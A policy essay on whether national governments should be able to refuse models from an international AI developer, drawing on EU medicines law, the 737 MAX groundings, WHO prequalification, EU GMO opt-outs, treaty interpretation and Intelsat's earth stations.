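The best evidence that binding approval can work comes from the EU, where one authorisation can allow a medicine to be sold in every member state. According to the European Commission, the medicines that must go through this centralised procedure include biotechnology products, medicines for rare diseases, and new active substances for cancer, AIDS, diabetes or neurodegenerative disorders. Other innovative medicines can use it.

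Under the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 726/2004* (2004), a company applies to the European Medicines Agency (EMA) to market a medicine. The agency's scientific committee has 210 days to give an opinion on the medicine's quality, safety and efficacy, not counting time the company spends answering questions. The agency only advises, and the European Commission makes the decision. The Commission prepares a draft decision within 15 days of the opinion, and member states normally have 22 days to comment in writing. A state can ask for the draft to be discussed at a full meeting of a committee of national representatives. If its comments raise important scientific questions that the agency missed, the file goes back to the agency. No state can block the draft alone, because that requires a large enough majority of states on the committee.

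The authorisation is then valid throughout the Union and has the same force in each country as one granted by that country's own regulator. If the authorisation is refused, no member state may let the company sell the medicine. That is stricter than anything in MacAskill's draft, which leaves a member's duties after a vote open to interpretation.

Member states nevertheless keep several powers. They set prices and decide whether their health systems will pay for the medicine, and for which uses. Their own civil and criminal liability law still applies to the manufacturer. The regulation also allows national laws that restrict contraceptives, abortion drugs or products made from particular types of cells, so a country can refuse some medicines on moral grounds even after the Commission has approved them. If urgent action is essential to protect health or the environment, a state can suspend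 use of a medicine on its territory, but it must tell the Commission and the agency why by the next working day. The Commission must then open a review at once, and the suspension can stay in place until there is a final decision.

An AI treaty could adopt much the same division of powers. A joint decision would settle whether a model was safe enough to offer, while each government would still decide whether to buy it for schools and hospitals, and its courts would hear claims for damage. If a government refused to buy a model, private firms could still use it, just as patients can still buy a medicine that isn't reimbursed.

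The EU's experience with medicines also weakens the argument about uneven release. A central authorisation allows a company to sell in every member state but doesn't require it to, and firms often launch in richer countries first. The EU has just reformed these rules. EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026) reports that the new regulation enters into force on 23 December 2026, with most provisions applying from December 2028. In the compromise text from February, the Council of the EU (2026) kept central authorisation and cut the time for the scientific opinion to 180 days. It also allowed a member state to ask a company to supply a protected medicine on that state's market. If more than one state complains that the company has consistently failed to do so, the Commission must make it negotiate in good faith. The addition of these rules suggests that a single approval was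 not enough to get medicines to patients everywhere. An AI treaty that promised equal access would need a duty to supply as well as a shared decision.

There are two reasons to be careful with the comparison. First, EU countries accept binding decisions within an extensive system of shared law and courts, which a new AI organisation would not have, and even they can opt out of growing genetically modified crops that the EU has authorised. Second, EMA reviews medicines that companies want to sell, and it can reject them without losing an investment of its own. In MacAskill's plan, the governments that vote on release are also shareholders who profit from it, and the US would have the most votes and the most money at stake.

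### When the approver is wrong

A single approver can make a mistake, or be too close to the product's maker to see one. If its decision binds everyone, no one else can act. In March 2019, by contrast, many countries grounded the Boeing 737 MAX while the regulator that had certified it still considered it safe.

That regulator was the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). American law allowed it to delegate parts of the certification work to Boeing employees because they knew the aircraft best, which is much the same reason people give for trusting an AI developer's tests. In October 2018 a 737 MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Boeing 737 MAX Crashes Shake Confidence in International Air Safety*, the FAA issued an emergency directive on 7 November telling US airlines what pilots should do if a faulty sensor reading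 made the plane push its nose down repeatedly. The 737 MAX kept flying, and on 10 March 2019 one operated by Ethiopian Airlines crashed shortly after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

Ethiopian Airlines grounded its remaining MAX 8 aircraft the next day, 11 March (Piechowicz, *Grounding*), and China's regulator grounded the plane the same day. By the end of 12 March the UK, Australia and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had followed. EASA's ban covered all flights within, to or from Europe, and Creedy (2019), in *Europe, US at odds over 737 MAX groundings*, noted that only the US and Canada were still flying large numbers of the planes. New Zealand, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam joined on 13 March (Fortune, 2019), while the FAA was still repeating that it saw no safety issue. Canada grounded the plane later that day, and a few hours afterwards President Trump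 announced that the FAA would do the same. The FAA explained in its *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2019) that investigators had found new information showing similarities between the two crashes.

Under the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, each country is responsible for the airworthiness of aircraft on its own register, so China's order for its own airlines to ground the MAX was uncontroversial. Bans on foreign planes are harder to justify, because Article 33 requires countries to recognise each other's airworthiness certificates. FlightGlobal's *Why the Max grounding challenged principle of mutual recognition* observes that closing airspace to every operator's MAX appeared to contradict that article.

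The convention contains two possible answers. Article 33 protects a certificate only if the requirements behind it meet the convention's minimum standards, so a country could argue that the MAX's certificate no longer deserved recognition. Article 9 also lets a country temporarily restrict flying over its territory in an emergency or for public safety, provided it doesn't discriminate by nationality, though it is debatable whether that covers a ban on one type of aircraft. The US itself used the minimum-standards argument when it lifted its own grounding in November 2020. In its *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order*, the FAA said it would rely on Article 33 and the convention's airworthiness annex to restrict foreign MAX aircraft whose home regulators did not require the redesign or something equally safe.

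Even a system built on mutual recognition left countries enough room to protect themselves, and they needed it. *Rebuilding U.S. Aviation Leadership* (Almond, 2019) points out that the US was well above the world average in implementing international aviation standards. Yet the FAA was among the last regulators to act, so the same could happen to a new AI organisation assessing a model it had built itself.

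Defenders of binding decisions can reasonably reply that the treaty could separate the people who assess models from the people who build them, as the EU does with medicines. Also as in EU medicines law, a member that saw an urgent danger could suspend the model at home and give its reasons, and the suspension would force a central review. That power would have been enough in March 2019, when China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX only two days before the FAA did. EASA, acting for many countries at once, also grounded the aircraft before the FAA, so the episode doesn't show that every decision should be national.

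The brake would not help a country that still disagreed after the review. China did not clear the 737 MAX until December 2021, more than a year after the FAA. It may have been more cautious or may have been using the plane as leverage in its trade dispute with Washington, and outsiders could not easily tell which. Under a rule like the EU's, China would have had to let the plane back in once the central body had made its final decision. Supporters of binding decisions would see that as protection against political refusals. But a government that sincerely thought the central body was wrong a second time would have no lawful way to keep the product out.

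## The view that the international body should assess and each country decide

A third view of local deployment is that the international body should test each model once and send the results to every national regulator, and each regulator should then decide for its own country by a deadline. Medicines regulators call this reliance, meaning that they use another body's assessment but make the decision themselves. A regulator that departed from the international body's conclusion would have to explain why, so that outsiders could judge its decision. China's long grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX was hard to judge because outsiders didn't know the reasons for it.

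Nobody seems to have proposed this view in any detail for an international developer. Ho and colleagues came close when they suggested that states could refuse imports of AI from uncertified countries. Their scheme keeps AI out when a certificate is missing, whereas under this view a country could refuse a model even after the international body had assessed it favourably. The case for this view has to be inferred from how countries handle medicines and genetically modified maize.

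### One assessment and many decisions

Tests for dangers that are the same everywhere, such as help with designing a pathogen, are expensive to repeat. Whether a model gives safe advice to a nurse in rural Kenya depends on local conditions, and a Kenyan regulator could check this fairly cheaply. It makes sense for the international body to run the expensive tests once and leave the rest to national regulators, who know their own countries.

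African medicines regulators already share work this way. ZaZiBoNa, a group of southern African regulators, makes joint recommendations, and each country then makes its own decision. *Pharmaceutical regulatory harmonization in Africa*, a review of the continent's joint schemes, reports that each recommendation costs ZaZiBoNa only $2,768.

Sharing the work would also answer some of the complaints about the other two views. If regulators trusted the shared tests, few would need their own copy of the weights. A country with a tiny share of the votes could still refuse a model that the larger members had approved. A deadline would make it harder for a country to refuse by doing nothing, as Bangladesh has in effect done with Golden Rice.

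The duty to give reasons may be the most useful part. If Kenya refused a model for misreading dosage instructions in Swahili, Tanzania would want to know, and it couldn't learn this from a refusal without reasons. A large member could still use access to its market to bargain, but it would have to find a pretext that other regulators could check.

### How WHO prequalifies a medicine

The World Health Organization (WHO) has prequalified vaccines since 1987 and medicines since 2001. This quality check is meant to tell UN agencies and member states whether a product is acceptable "in principle" for them to buy (WHO, 2021).

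WHO publishes invitations that name the products it wants to assess. A manufacturer applies with a dossier of data on the product's ingredients, manufacture and clinical performance. WHO screens the application and rejects it if the product isn't on an invitation or the dossier has serious gaps. Assessors then review the whole dossier, and inspectors plan a visit to the factory. Inspectors carried out 186 inspections in 2025, 135 of them on site, according to WHO's annual report, *Department of Regulation and Prequalification* (2026). About two-thirds of the assessors at recent sessions came from low- and middle-income countries, so some of the countries that rely on the assessments also help to write them.

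For a full assessment of a medicine, WHO aims to spend no more than 270 days on its own work and expects the manufacturer to need up to 450 days to answer questions. WHO is much faster when it can rely on an assessment by a regulator it trusts. It did this for the first lenacapavir products, which prevent HIV infection, and prequalified them in 36 days.

A product that passes goes on a public list. WHO states there that listing does not imply approval, which is the "sole prerogative of national authorities". UNICEF, the vaccine fund Gavi and the Global Fund, which pays for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria treatment, spend billions of dollars a year on medical products and use prequalification as assurance of quality. Manufacturers therefore have a strong reason to apply, even though the result binds no country. WHO continues to monitor listed products and can suspend or remove them.

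An assessor of AI models would have no comparable group of buyers backing it. But development banks and UN agencies could agree to pay only for models that had passed its assessment, which would give poorer countries some of the same protection.

### How national regulators use WHO's reports

Each country once reviewed a prequalified product again from the beginning. In 2012 WHO began piloting the collaborative registration procedure, under which it gives national regulators the unpublished reports behind a product's listing. WHO (2016) sets out the rules.

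The manufacturer applies to a national regulator with the same technical dossier that WHO approved, and consents to WHO sharing its reports. Within 30 days WHO provides its full assessment and inspection reports and any laboratory results. It leaves out secrets that belong to someone else, such as an ingredient supplier's manufacturing method, unless the owner agrees. Each regulator normally names up to three people who can open the reports on a restricted website. They sign a confidentiality undertaking and may show the reports only to colleagues who need them for the review and have accepted similar obligations.

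The regulator then has 90 calendar days to decide, although WHO prefers 60. Time the manufacturer spends answering questions does not count. According to slides from WHO (2017), the regulator can use the reports to recognise WHO's conclusion, verify that the product is the same one, organise a second review, or reach a different conclusion and justify it.

Within 30 days of its decision, the regulator must report it to WHO and explain any deviation. Deviations include refusing the product and approving it with different uses, doses, warnings or shelf life. A regulator can also withdraw from the procedure for a particular product, but it must explain that too. If it misses the deadline without a good reason, WHO can raise the matter with the head of the authority, but the rules provide no penalty.

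By December 2025, 69 national authorities and the Caribbean Community (CARICOM) had joined the procedure for prequalified medicines and vaccines. Other versions of the procedure cover diagnostic tests, mosquito-control products, and medicines that trusted national regulators have assessed instead of WHO. Countries registered 198 products through all versions in 2025, bringing the total since the start to 1,712.

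| Measure of speed | Result |
|---|---|
| Prequalified products that countries registered within 90 days, 2025 | 53% (WHO's target was 60%) |
| The same measure, 2024 | 69% |
| Products assessed by trusted national regulators and registered within 90 days, 2025 | 67% (target 40%) |
| Median time for that second group, including the applicant's time, 2025 | 111 working days |
| Average time for 38 diagnostic tests | 71 days |

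The median comes from slides by WHO (2025) and the figure for diagnostic tests from a separate WHO presentation. Rethink Priorities' *An overview of WHO prequalification* gives two years as a conservative estimate for ordinary national registration, compared with a median of 90 days with the shared reports. The gap is very large, but part of it may come from companies picking easy cases, since they choose which products to put through the procedure and in which countries.

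The fastest decisions take only a few weeks. On 4 November 2025 Zambia approved lenacapavir after 12 working days of review, using a trusted regulator's assessment, and Zimbabwe followed after 18. But almost half of prequalified products missed the 90-day target in 2025. In the East African scheme for joint reviews, countries took a median of seven months to register a product after the joint recommendation, against a target of three. Deadlines help, but countries may treat them as optional if missing them has no consequences.

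### When a country and WHO reach different answers

Regulators in Zimbabwe and the United States took different views of the dapivirine ring, which women insert to reduce their risk of HIV. WHO prequalified the ring in November 2020, and *Efficient regulatory approval of two novel HIV prevention interventions* credits the prequalification with helping Zimbabwe to approve it quickly. In the United States, the developer withdrew its application in December 2021, after the Food and Drug Administration indicated that it was unlikely to approve the ring for American women. The ring had cut infections by roughly a third in trials, and American women could already get preventive pills that protect better if taken daily.

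This was not a formal refusal, and the US did not have to report it to anyone because it does not take part in WHO's procedure. But two competent regulators could look at the same trials and disagree without either making a mistake. A product that adds little in one country may add a lot in another, and WHO cannot settle that centrally.

Abortion drugs are a harder case. *Availability of medical abortion medicines in eight countries* reports that only Nepal had registered a pack combining the two usual drugs that was prequalified by WHO or approved by a strict regulator. Rwanda had registered no abortion medicines. Approval could take 90 days where regulators used reliance or another fast track, and up to five years where they didn't. A medicine's missing registration doesn't prove that a regulator refused it, because the manufacturer may never have applied. The eight countries' abortion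 laws also varied widely, and better reports on tablet quality would not have changed them.

Countries sometimes approve a product before WHO does. India licensed the International Vaccine Institute's cholera vaccine about two years before WHO prequalified it. Ghana approved the malaria vaccine R21 in April 2023, before its developers had published the results of the final-stage trial. That made the vaccine lawful in Ghana, but the big international buyers still waited for WHO, which prequalified it that December. Early approval of an AI model would achieve even less, since the developer could withhold the weights until it had finished its own assessment.

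### The EU's opt-out for genetically modified crops

WHO lets a regulator disagree for any reason, as long as it states the reason. The EU handles genetically modified crops differently. It assesses the risks and authorises a crop centrally, much as it does with medicines, but a member state can then ban growing the crop on its own territory.

Before 2015, a government that wanted to ban an authorised crop generally had to produce new scientific evidence of a risk. Many governments objected for other reasons, such as voters' dislike of the crops or a wish to protect a particular kind of farming, but they presented these objections as disputes about safety. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2015/412* (2015) gave them two ways to refuse a crop without claiming a safety risk.

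The easier way for a state to keep a crop out is to demand, while the application is under review, that the authorisation exclude all or part of its territory. The state has 45 days after the central assessment arrives to do this, and it need not give a reason. The Commission passes the demand to the company, which has 30 days to object. If the company does not object, the authorisation excludes that territory.

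If the company objects, or the state never made a demand, the state can still pass its own ban, but it must give compelling grounds. The directive's examples are environmental policy, town and country planning, land use, social and economic effects, keeping modified material out of other products, agricultural policy, and public policy, which cannot be the only ground. The ban must be proportionate and non-discriminatory, and it must not conflict with the central assessment of environmental risk. The state sends a draft to the Commission and waits 75 days, during which nobody may plant the crop there. The Commission can make non-binding comments.

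In 2015, the directive gave member states six months to ask for all or part of their territory to be excluded from the cultivation of crops that were already authorised or awaiting authorisation. Nineteen of the 28 did so for MON 810, an insect-resistant maize made by Monsanto, according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2016/321* (2016). Seventeen asked to exclude their whole territory, although Germany made an exception for research. Belgium asked to exclude only Wallonia, and the UK only Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Monsanto did not object to any of the requests.

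An Italian farmer planted the genetically modified maize despite the national ban. The authorities ordered him to destroy it and fined him, and he challenged the ban. On 5 February 2026, the EU's highest court upheld the procedure that allowed the ban (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Member States may under certain conditions prohibit the cultivation of genetically modified organisms*, 2026). The judges relied heavily on the fact that the company holding the authorisation had not objected, because a state has to justify its ban only if the company objects. They also noted that Italians could still import and buy products containing the maize. Geraci, in *The Regionalisation of the EU Single Food Market*, reads the judgment as a departure from a system centred on science.

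An AI treaty could borrow the list of grounds. A government that didn't want chatbots teaching seven-year-olds could give that as its reason, without claiming that the model was dangerous. It could not reopen the question of whether the model helps people build weapons, because the central assessment would have settled that. The limit on trade would also carry over, so a country could keep a model out of its schools and courts but would still have to admit a drug that a foreign laboratory had designed with it.

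Monsanto's silence is a less reliable guide to how an international developer would respond. Monsanto sold little of the maize in Europe and had little to gain from opposing 19 governments. An international developer that depended on sales for its income might object to every demand. But the demands would come from its own members, and it would need their money and votes.

### What a shared AI file would contain

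An international body could send national regulators an evaluation file modeled on WHO's reports. No such file exists, so the following version is an inference from the medicines procedure.

| Part of the file | Counterpart for a medicine | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Product specification | A digital fingerprint of the weights, the standing instructions and filters that come with the model, and the tools it can use |
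| Training | Manufacturing record | Where the data came from, which languages it covers, what personal information it includes |
| Dangerous abilities | Safety data | Each test, the number of attempts, the scores, and how testers tried to get round the safeguards |
| Reliability | Efficacy data | Error rates by language, subject and type of user |
| Inspection | Factory inspection report | How the developer protects the weights, watches for misuse and handles incidents |
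| Open questions | Assessors' queries | Disagreements among the testers and a list of what they did not test |

The regulator would also need a way to test the exact model version in the file with its own questions. This would be equivalent to sending samples to a national laboratory, but far cheaper.

WHO's confidentiality rules would be too loose for parts of this file. Three people at each of 69 authorities could open it, more than 200 in all. That is acceptable for a factory's trade secrets, but a detailed account of how testers got a model to help with a pathogen could be dangerous if misused. Most regulators could receive only the scores and the testers' conclusions, while a few cleared experts read the rest in a secure room. Most regulators would then have to accept the most alarming part of the assessment without seeing the evidence for it.

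The fingerprint matters because reliance works only if the national product is the same as the one the central body tested. WHO takes a product off its list of collaborative registrations if the national version diverges from the prequalified one. *Improving the efficiency of the regulatory approvals of HIV in vitro diagnostics* explains that this condition easily becomes an obstacle, because a test must keep the same name, design, factory, labels and instructions, but countries have different rules on labels and instructions. A licensee that fine-tuned the international developer's model on local medical records would change the product much more than a new label would, and the shared file would no longer cover the resulting model.

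### Local questions the file would leave open

Language is the most obvious gap in central testing. Suppose testers ask a model 1,000 medical questions in English and find 20 dangerous answers, then ask 50 in Swahili and find one. The observed error rate is 2% in both languages. By a standard calculation, these results are consistent with a true error rate of about 1.2% to 3.1% in English, but anywhere from under 0.1% to almost 11% in Swahili. Both results would appear as 2% in a summary, but a Kenyan regulator would be right to ask for another 1,000 questions in Swahili.

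Some problems depend on the local health system, and translating more questions would not solve them. A model may correctly advise a patient to have a scan that the nearest hospital cannot perform. It may recommend the usual drug for an infection in a district where the bacteria are resistant to it. A false alarm that wastes ten minutes in Lisbon could cost a family in a remote village a week's income. Whether a model's benefits outweigh its errors depends on what people would do without it, as was true of the dapivirine ring.

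The file also could not settle whether a model complies with local law, because countries disagree about what a lender may ask, who may give legal advice, and what counts as defamation or blasphemy. The international body could report how the model behaves when it receives requests in these areas, but each regulator would have to compare that behaviour with its own country's laws. Some governments would use this freedom to demand censorship. A treaty could exclude certain grounds for refusal, as the EU directive does with arguments about environmental risk, but members would find it much harder to agree on a list that involved free speech.

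### How often updates would reopen the decision

A country's approval of a medicine can last for years with few changes. In 2025 WHO received 138 requests to change its 175 prequalified vaccines, fewer than one per vaccine. Under the collaborative procedure, the manufacturer tells national regulators about a change within 30 days of WHO accepting it. WHO then shares its findings if the change calls for regulatory action, and after another 30 days it treats a regulator that hasn't objected as having accepted the change.

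This timetable would work badly for AI. WHO has 30 days to share its reports and the regulator has 90 days to decide, so the process can take 120 days even without pauses. If an international developer released a new model every four months, a country could meet every deadline and still approve each model just as its successor arrived.

Some updates could go through without a new decision. A security fix should take effect at once. A minor change could follow WHO's rule that a country consents if it doesn't respond within 30 days. A newly trained model, or an existing one given the ability to send emails or make payments, would need a new decision from each country, and the developer would have to keep the previous version running for countries that hadn't yet decided.

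It is hard to decide which changes are minor. A developer can alter every medical answer a model gives by rewriting its standing instructions, without changing its weights. It would be safer to judge changes by how they affect the model's behaviour. The international body would run a fixed set of tests after each update, and a country's approval would lapse if the results fell by more than an agreed amount.

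Regulators of AI would have an advantage here over regulators of medicines, because their tests are much quicker to repeat than clinical trials. A regulator that has written 1,000 Swahili questions can put them to every new version of a model at little cost. It would need to keep the questions secret, or the developer could train the model to pass. It would also need a reliable way to mark the answers, which for medical advice still means paying doctors.

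### Other differences from medicines

A medicine comes with a stated use, so the regulator knows which disease it treats, roughly who will take it and at what dose, and can weigh the benefits against the harms for those people. A single assessment of this kind can't cover a general-purpose model, because someone can ask it to write a wedding speech and then to adjust an insulin dose, and the balance of benefit and harm is different for each.

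A regulator could decide on uses instead, such as allowing the model in offices but not in hospital triage. Patients would still ask the office version about their insulin. Medicines have a milder form of this problem. Doctors often prescribe them for purposes that no regulator has approved, but a doctor still decides whether the patient gets the drug.

WHO's procedure also mostly serves generic medicines, which several companies make, so a regulator that rejects one company's tablets can often register another's. A regulator that rejected a model from a developer with an exclusive right would have no comparable model to approve instead.

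More seriously, WHO doesn't make the products it assesses. Rethink Priorities estimates that manufacturers' fees provide about 30% of the funding for its prequalification programme, and most of the rest comes from the global health agency Unitaid and the Gates Foundation. WHO may have some reason to keep manufacturers happy but, like the EU's medicines agency, it has not invested in the products itself. Countries could not sensibly rely in the same way on a file that an international developer wrote about its own model. The third view therefore needs a separate assessor with full access to the model, preferably with staff on loan from national regulators who could report any pressure from the developer to their home regulators.

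### Regulators too weak to say no

Critics could object that most countries would only pretend to decide. In *Reliance and Collaborative Registration Procedure*, Mubangizi (2023), the head of WHO prequalification, put the share of national medicines regulators with inadequate functions at over 70%. AI regulators are newer and have fewer experts to hire. A small office with a long technical file and a 90-day deadline would probably just sign. The country would then have the disadvantages of a binding central decision, and its own minister would be responsible for it. If this objection is right, Zambia's 12-day approval of lenacapavir is less impressive.

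Supporters of this view reply that signing off on the international body's assessment can be a sensible decision. WHO's rules expressly allow a regulator to adopt another authority's conclusion without further scientific review. A small office that repeated the assessment would do it less well, and ignoring the assessment might lead to even worse decisions. In the study of abortion medicines, four of the eight countries had registered combination packs that neither WHO nor a strict regulator had approved. Those regulators had used their own judgment, which probably did not make their patients safer.

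A regulator that signs today can also act later. When one country in WHO's procedure suspends a product, the others that registered it through the procedure learn of it, so a weak regulator can benefit from a strong one's vigilance. Regulators can also improve. In 2025, WHO found that Ethiopia's regulator had reached the level it considers stable and well-functioning, and 62 member states now have regulators at or above that level.

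This reply works well for tests that are the same everywhere. It works less well for language, hospitals and local law, because an office that merely signs approvals will skip these, and nobody else will have checked them. A treaty could require and fund a short local review before any approval counted. Small countries could also do the review together, as Caribbean states do through CARICOM. Neighbours with a common language and similar hospitals could share one set of questions and a few people who know how to mark the answers.

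The central assessor could also be the weak one. WHO's regulation and prequalification department lost 35 experienced staff in 2025 after donors cut funding. That year it gave a first response within its 90-day target to only 27% of reportable changes to vaccines, against a goal of 80%, though it met its targets for almost every change to medicines. If an AI assessor fell behind in the same way, every country that relied on it would have to choose between waiting and approving a model that nobody had properly tested.

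## Whether an exclusive right to develop includes a right to deploy

One sentence in the founding treaty could settle who controls local deployment, but negotiators might leave it out. MacAskill's draft for Forethought lists deployment among the organisation's major decisions without stating what members must do once a decision is made, and the MAGIC paper limits only training. If states signed something similar and a member then refused to allow a model's deployment, lawyers would have to work out what the members had agreed to. No named author has done this for an international developer, so the arguments here are inferences from general treaty law and from Intelsat, the satellite organisation on which MacAskill modelled his draft.

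### Reading a treaty that doesn't mention deployment

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) contains most of the rules for interpreting treaties, including treaties that set up international organisations. The United States has never ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law, so they would probably apply to a US-led developer too.

Suppose the treaty's main clause is "Members shall ensure that only the Organisation trains models above the threshold", and its preamble promises safe AI for the benefit of all humanity. The organisation releases its first model, and Kenya bans it. Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a reader starts with the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. In ordinary usage, training a model and offering it to the public are different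 activities, so a promise to stop others from training does not seem to include an obligation to accept whatever the organisation makes.

The context for interpreting a treaty includes its preamble, its annexes and the rest of its text. Drafters who want to cover both development and deployment can easily name both, as the draft treaty banning superintelligence does. If a treaty mentioned deployment among the board's powers but not among the members' duties, the omission would look deliberate.

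Members' later conduct can also help show what the treaty means. If several countries refused models for years and nobody objected, their practice might show that all the parties understood the treaty to allow refusals. Records of the negotiations matter less, but a reader may use them to confirm a meaning, or to find one if the text remains obscure or leads to an absurd result.

The opposite reading relies on Article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which requires states to perform their treaties in good faith. In a 1997 case about dams on the Danube, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held that good faith means applying a treaty reasonably, so that its purpose can be realised. Banning one model after testing it seems compatible with that. A country that banned every model without testing any would have a weaker case, because the other members gave up training their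 own models on the understanding that a joint organisation would supply them all. If enough large markets closed to its models, the organisation would have no income and its models would benefit nobody.

A supporter of binding decisions could add that international organisations have implied powers. In 1949 the ICJ decided that the United Nations could claim compensation for injuries to its staff, although the UN Charter doesn't mention such claims, because the UN needed that power to do its work. The same reasoning is a good argument that an organisation that exists to build useful models may offer them to its members, but it doesn't follow that every member has to let them in.

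Article 27 prevents a state from using its own law as an excuse for breaking a treaty, so Kenya couldn't plead that a Kenyan statute forced its regulator to refuse. But the rule helps only after someone has shown that the treaty requires members to admit models, which is the point in dispute. It also doesn't cancel the regulator's decision. In many countries, officials would go on applying the national statute until parliament changed it, while the state answered to the other members for the breach. (EU law has its own rules on precedence.)

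### The right to use a river and the power to regulate it

The International Court of Justice dealt with a similar conflict between a treaty right and territorial control in *Dispute regarding Navigational and Related Rights* (2009). Under an 1858 treaty, the San Juan River belongs to Nicaragua, but Costa Rica may navigate part of it freely for purposes of commerce. Nicaragua made boats stop at its posts, checked passengers' papers, banned travel at night and demanded visas, among other things. The court allowed most of these rules but rejected the visa requirement because the power to refuse a visa would have let Nicaragua decide who could use the right.

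The court also held that Nicaragua could regulate navigation if its rules had a legitimate purpose, did not discriminate, were reasonable, and did not make the right impossible to exercise or substantially impede it. Applied to AI, this test would let a country demand documents, run tests in its own language and keep a model out of hospital triage, but it would not allow a blanket ban. Supporters of binding decisions would find the case harder to rely on, because Costa Rica had an express right to use the river, and a treaty that only bans rival training gives the organisation no comparable right to enter a market.

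The judgment is less helpful to national regulators on two other points. Nicaragua argued that the court should read Costa Rica's right narrowly because it limited Nicaragua's sovereignty. The judges agreed that one cannot presume such limits, as in the *Lotus* case, but refused to narrow a limit that the parties had written down. They also gave "commerce" its present meaning, which covers tourism, rather than its meaning in 1858. The meaning of "train" could change in the same way. If models of the 2040s kept adjusting their weights while people used them, running one in Nairobi might count as training, and the exclusive right would then cover some forms of use.

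A treaty that doesn't mention deployment probably leaves a member free to refuse particular models. A policy of refusing them all would be open to serious challenge, especially if the treaty also required members to further its aims. Even if the challenge succeeded, the other members' remedy would be awkward. The Vienna Convention defines a material breach as an unlawful repudiation of the treaty or a violation of a provision essential to its purpose. If the other members all agreed that one had occurred, Article 60 would let them suspend the treaty between themselves and the offender. But suspension would also release the offender from its promise not to train large models, which the other members would want to keep in force.

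### Who owned Intelsat's earth stations

Intelsat is the closest real example of a treaty organisation that ran an advanced technology for most of the world. It launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every inhabited continent by 1969. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), it kept a near-monopoly on international communication satellites for over a decade. A telephone call over Intelsat went up to a satellite from an earth station (a large dish and its equipment) in one country and came down to an earth station in another, where the local telephone network carried it to the recipient. Intelsat owned the satellites and the equipment that controlled them, while members had the right to own and operate the earth stations.

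The first treaty dates from 1964 and appears in the UK Treaty Series as *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). Each government either signed a second, commercial agreement itself or chose a public or private telecommunications body to sign it. The Philippines, for example, chose the Philippine Communications Satellite Corporation. Domestic law governed relations between this body, known as the country's signatory, and its government. It also applied to the contracts under which telecommunications companies used the satellites and served the public.

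An earth station could use the satellites only if both the host country and Intelsat's governing committee agreed. The local signatory had to submit the application, even if another company would own the station, so the committee couldn't place a station in a country that didn't want one. The committee then looked at technical matters, such as the station's equipment and how many stations a satellite could handle at once.

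The permanent treaty of 1971, the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1981), kept this arrangement. Intelsat's board set the criteria for approving stations and monitored their performance, and the signatories answered to Intelsat for their stations' compliance. The treaty also provided for members that didn't use the satellites, though they still had to hold a minimum investment share, which the operating agreement fixed at 0.05%. A country could evidently belong to Intelsat and pay for it without being obliged to let its signals in.

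### Intelsat had no exclusive right

Both treaties stated the aim of a single global system only in their preambles. Forethought reports that the 1964 arrangements ruled out regional systems and that the US wanted to keep that ban. Under the compromise the other members got in 1971, a country that planned its own satellites for domestic calls had to consult Intelsat's board about technical compatibility. For international calls, it also had to consult the assembly of member states about whether the new system would do Intelsat significant economic harm.

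Intelsat's assembly and board could respond only with recommendations, which they had to make within six months. Satellites used solely for national security were exempt. But the treaty required members to act in ways that furthered its principles, and the assembly could treat a member that broke its obligations as having withdrawn. A government that ignored a recommendation therefore took some legal risk, though the rules on rivals gave Intelsat no veto. Domestic systems began to compete with Intelsat in the 1970s and regional ones in the 1980s, and its members privatised it in 2001.

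Intelsat dominated mostly because of American technology and the cost of building a rival system. A ban on training rival models would be much stricter. A country that disliked Intelsat's terms could eventually use another satellite or a cable. A ban would remove that kind of alternative, which would make national control over local deployment more valuable.

Intersputnik, the Soviet-led competitor, made the same choice about earth stations, though it had no wish to imitate Washington. Under its *Establishment Agreement*, the stations belonged to the states or recognised agencies that operated them.

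### How the US regulated its own participant

The American signatory was the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), a privately owned company that began in February 1963 with a mandate from Congress, according to COMSAT's history of its first fifteen years. The US president appointed three of its fifteen directors. COMSAT started with about 60% of the votes in Intelsat and, during Intelsat's early years, also managed the satellite system for the other members.

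COMSAT nevertheless had to obey the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator. The Communications Satellite Act of 1962 required COMSAT to get the FCC's authorisation for every earth station it built in the United States. The FCC also regulated COMSAT's rates and ensured that telephone companies had fair access to the satellites. In 1966 the FCC decided that COMSAT should normally sell capacity to those companies rather than directly to the public. Later that year it gave them a half share in the American earth stations.

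COMSAT ran the satellites for Intelsat's other members, but the FCC decided who could sell the service in the United States. The FCC had this power because COMSAT was an American company with property in the United States. It didn't need to give orders to Intelsat, and it had no say over a station in Kenya, where the authorities dealt with Kenya's own signatory. By its tenth anniversary, COMSAT counted earth stations in 49 countries.

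For an AI developer, the equivalent of a signatory would be a licensee. Each country would have one licensee, which its government would choose and regulate under its own law. The developer would supply the model and check that the licensee kept it secure. Neither could serve the public without the other. This arrangement would suit the view that national regulators keep full authority, and would also work if the international body did most of the testing.

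### A model that needs no dish

Intelsat is better evidence of what negotiators would choose than of how to read a treaty that doesn't address the question. Its members stated in the agreement that domestic law would govern signatories and services to the public, just as ITER's members wrote Article 14. They also had little choice. Forethought points out that other countries had to build ground stations or let Americans build them, so the United States needed their consent.

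In the 1960s, a country had to act to let in Intelsat's signal, because receiving it took an earth station with a dish as wide as a large house, and the government could stop one by refusing a permit. People can use an online model on the phones they already own, so the government would have to act to keep it out. Governments later lost this means of control over satellites too, when broadcasters began transmitting straight to small dishes on people's roofs.

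A treaty could partly restore national control over local deployment. The developer's servers could accept requests only from accounts opened by a national licensee, as Intelsat served only approved stations. This would work as long as the developer cooperated, but not for published weights. A member might want the treaty to require this restriction, rather than leave it to a policy that the developer's board could change.

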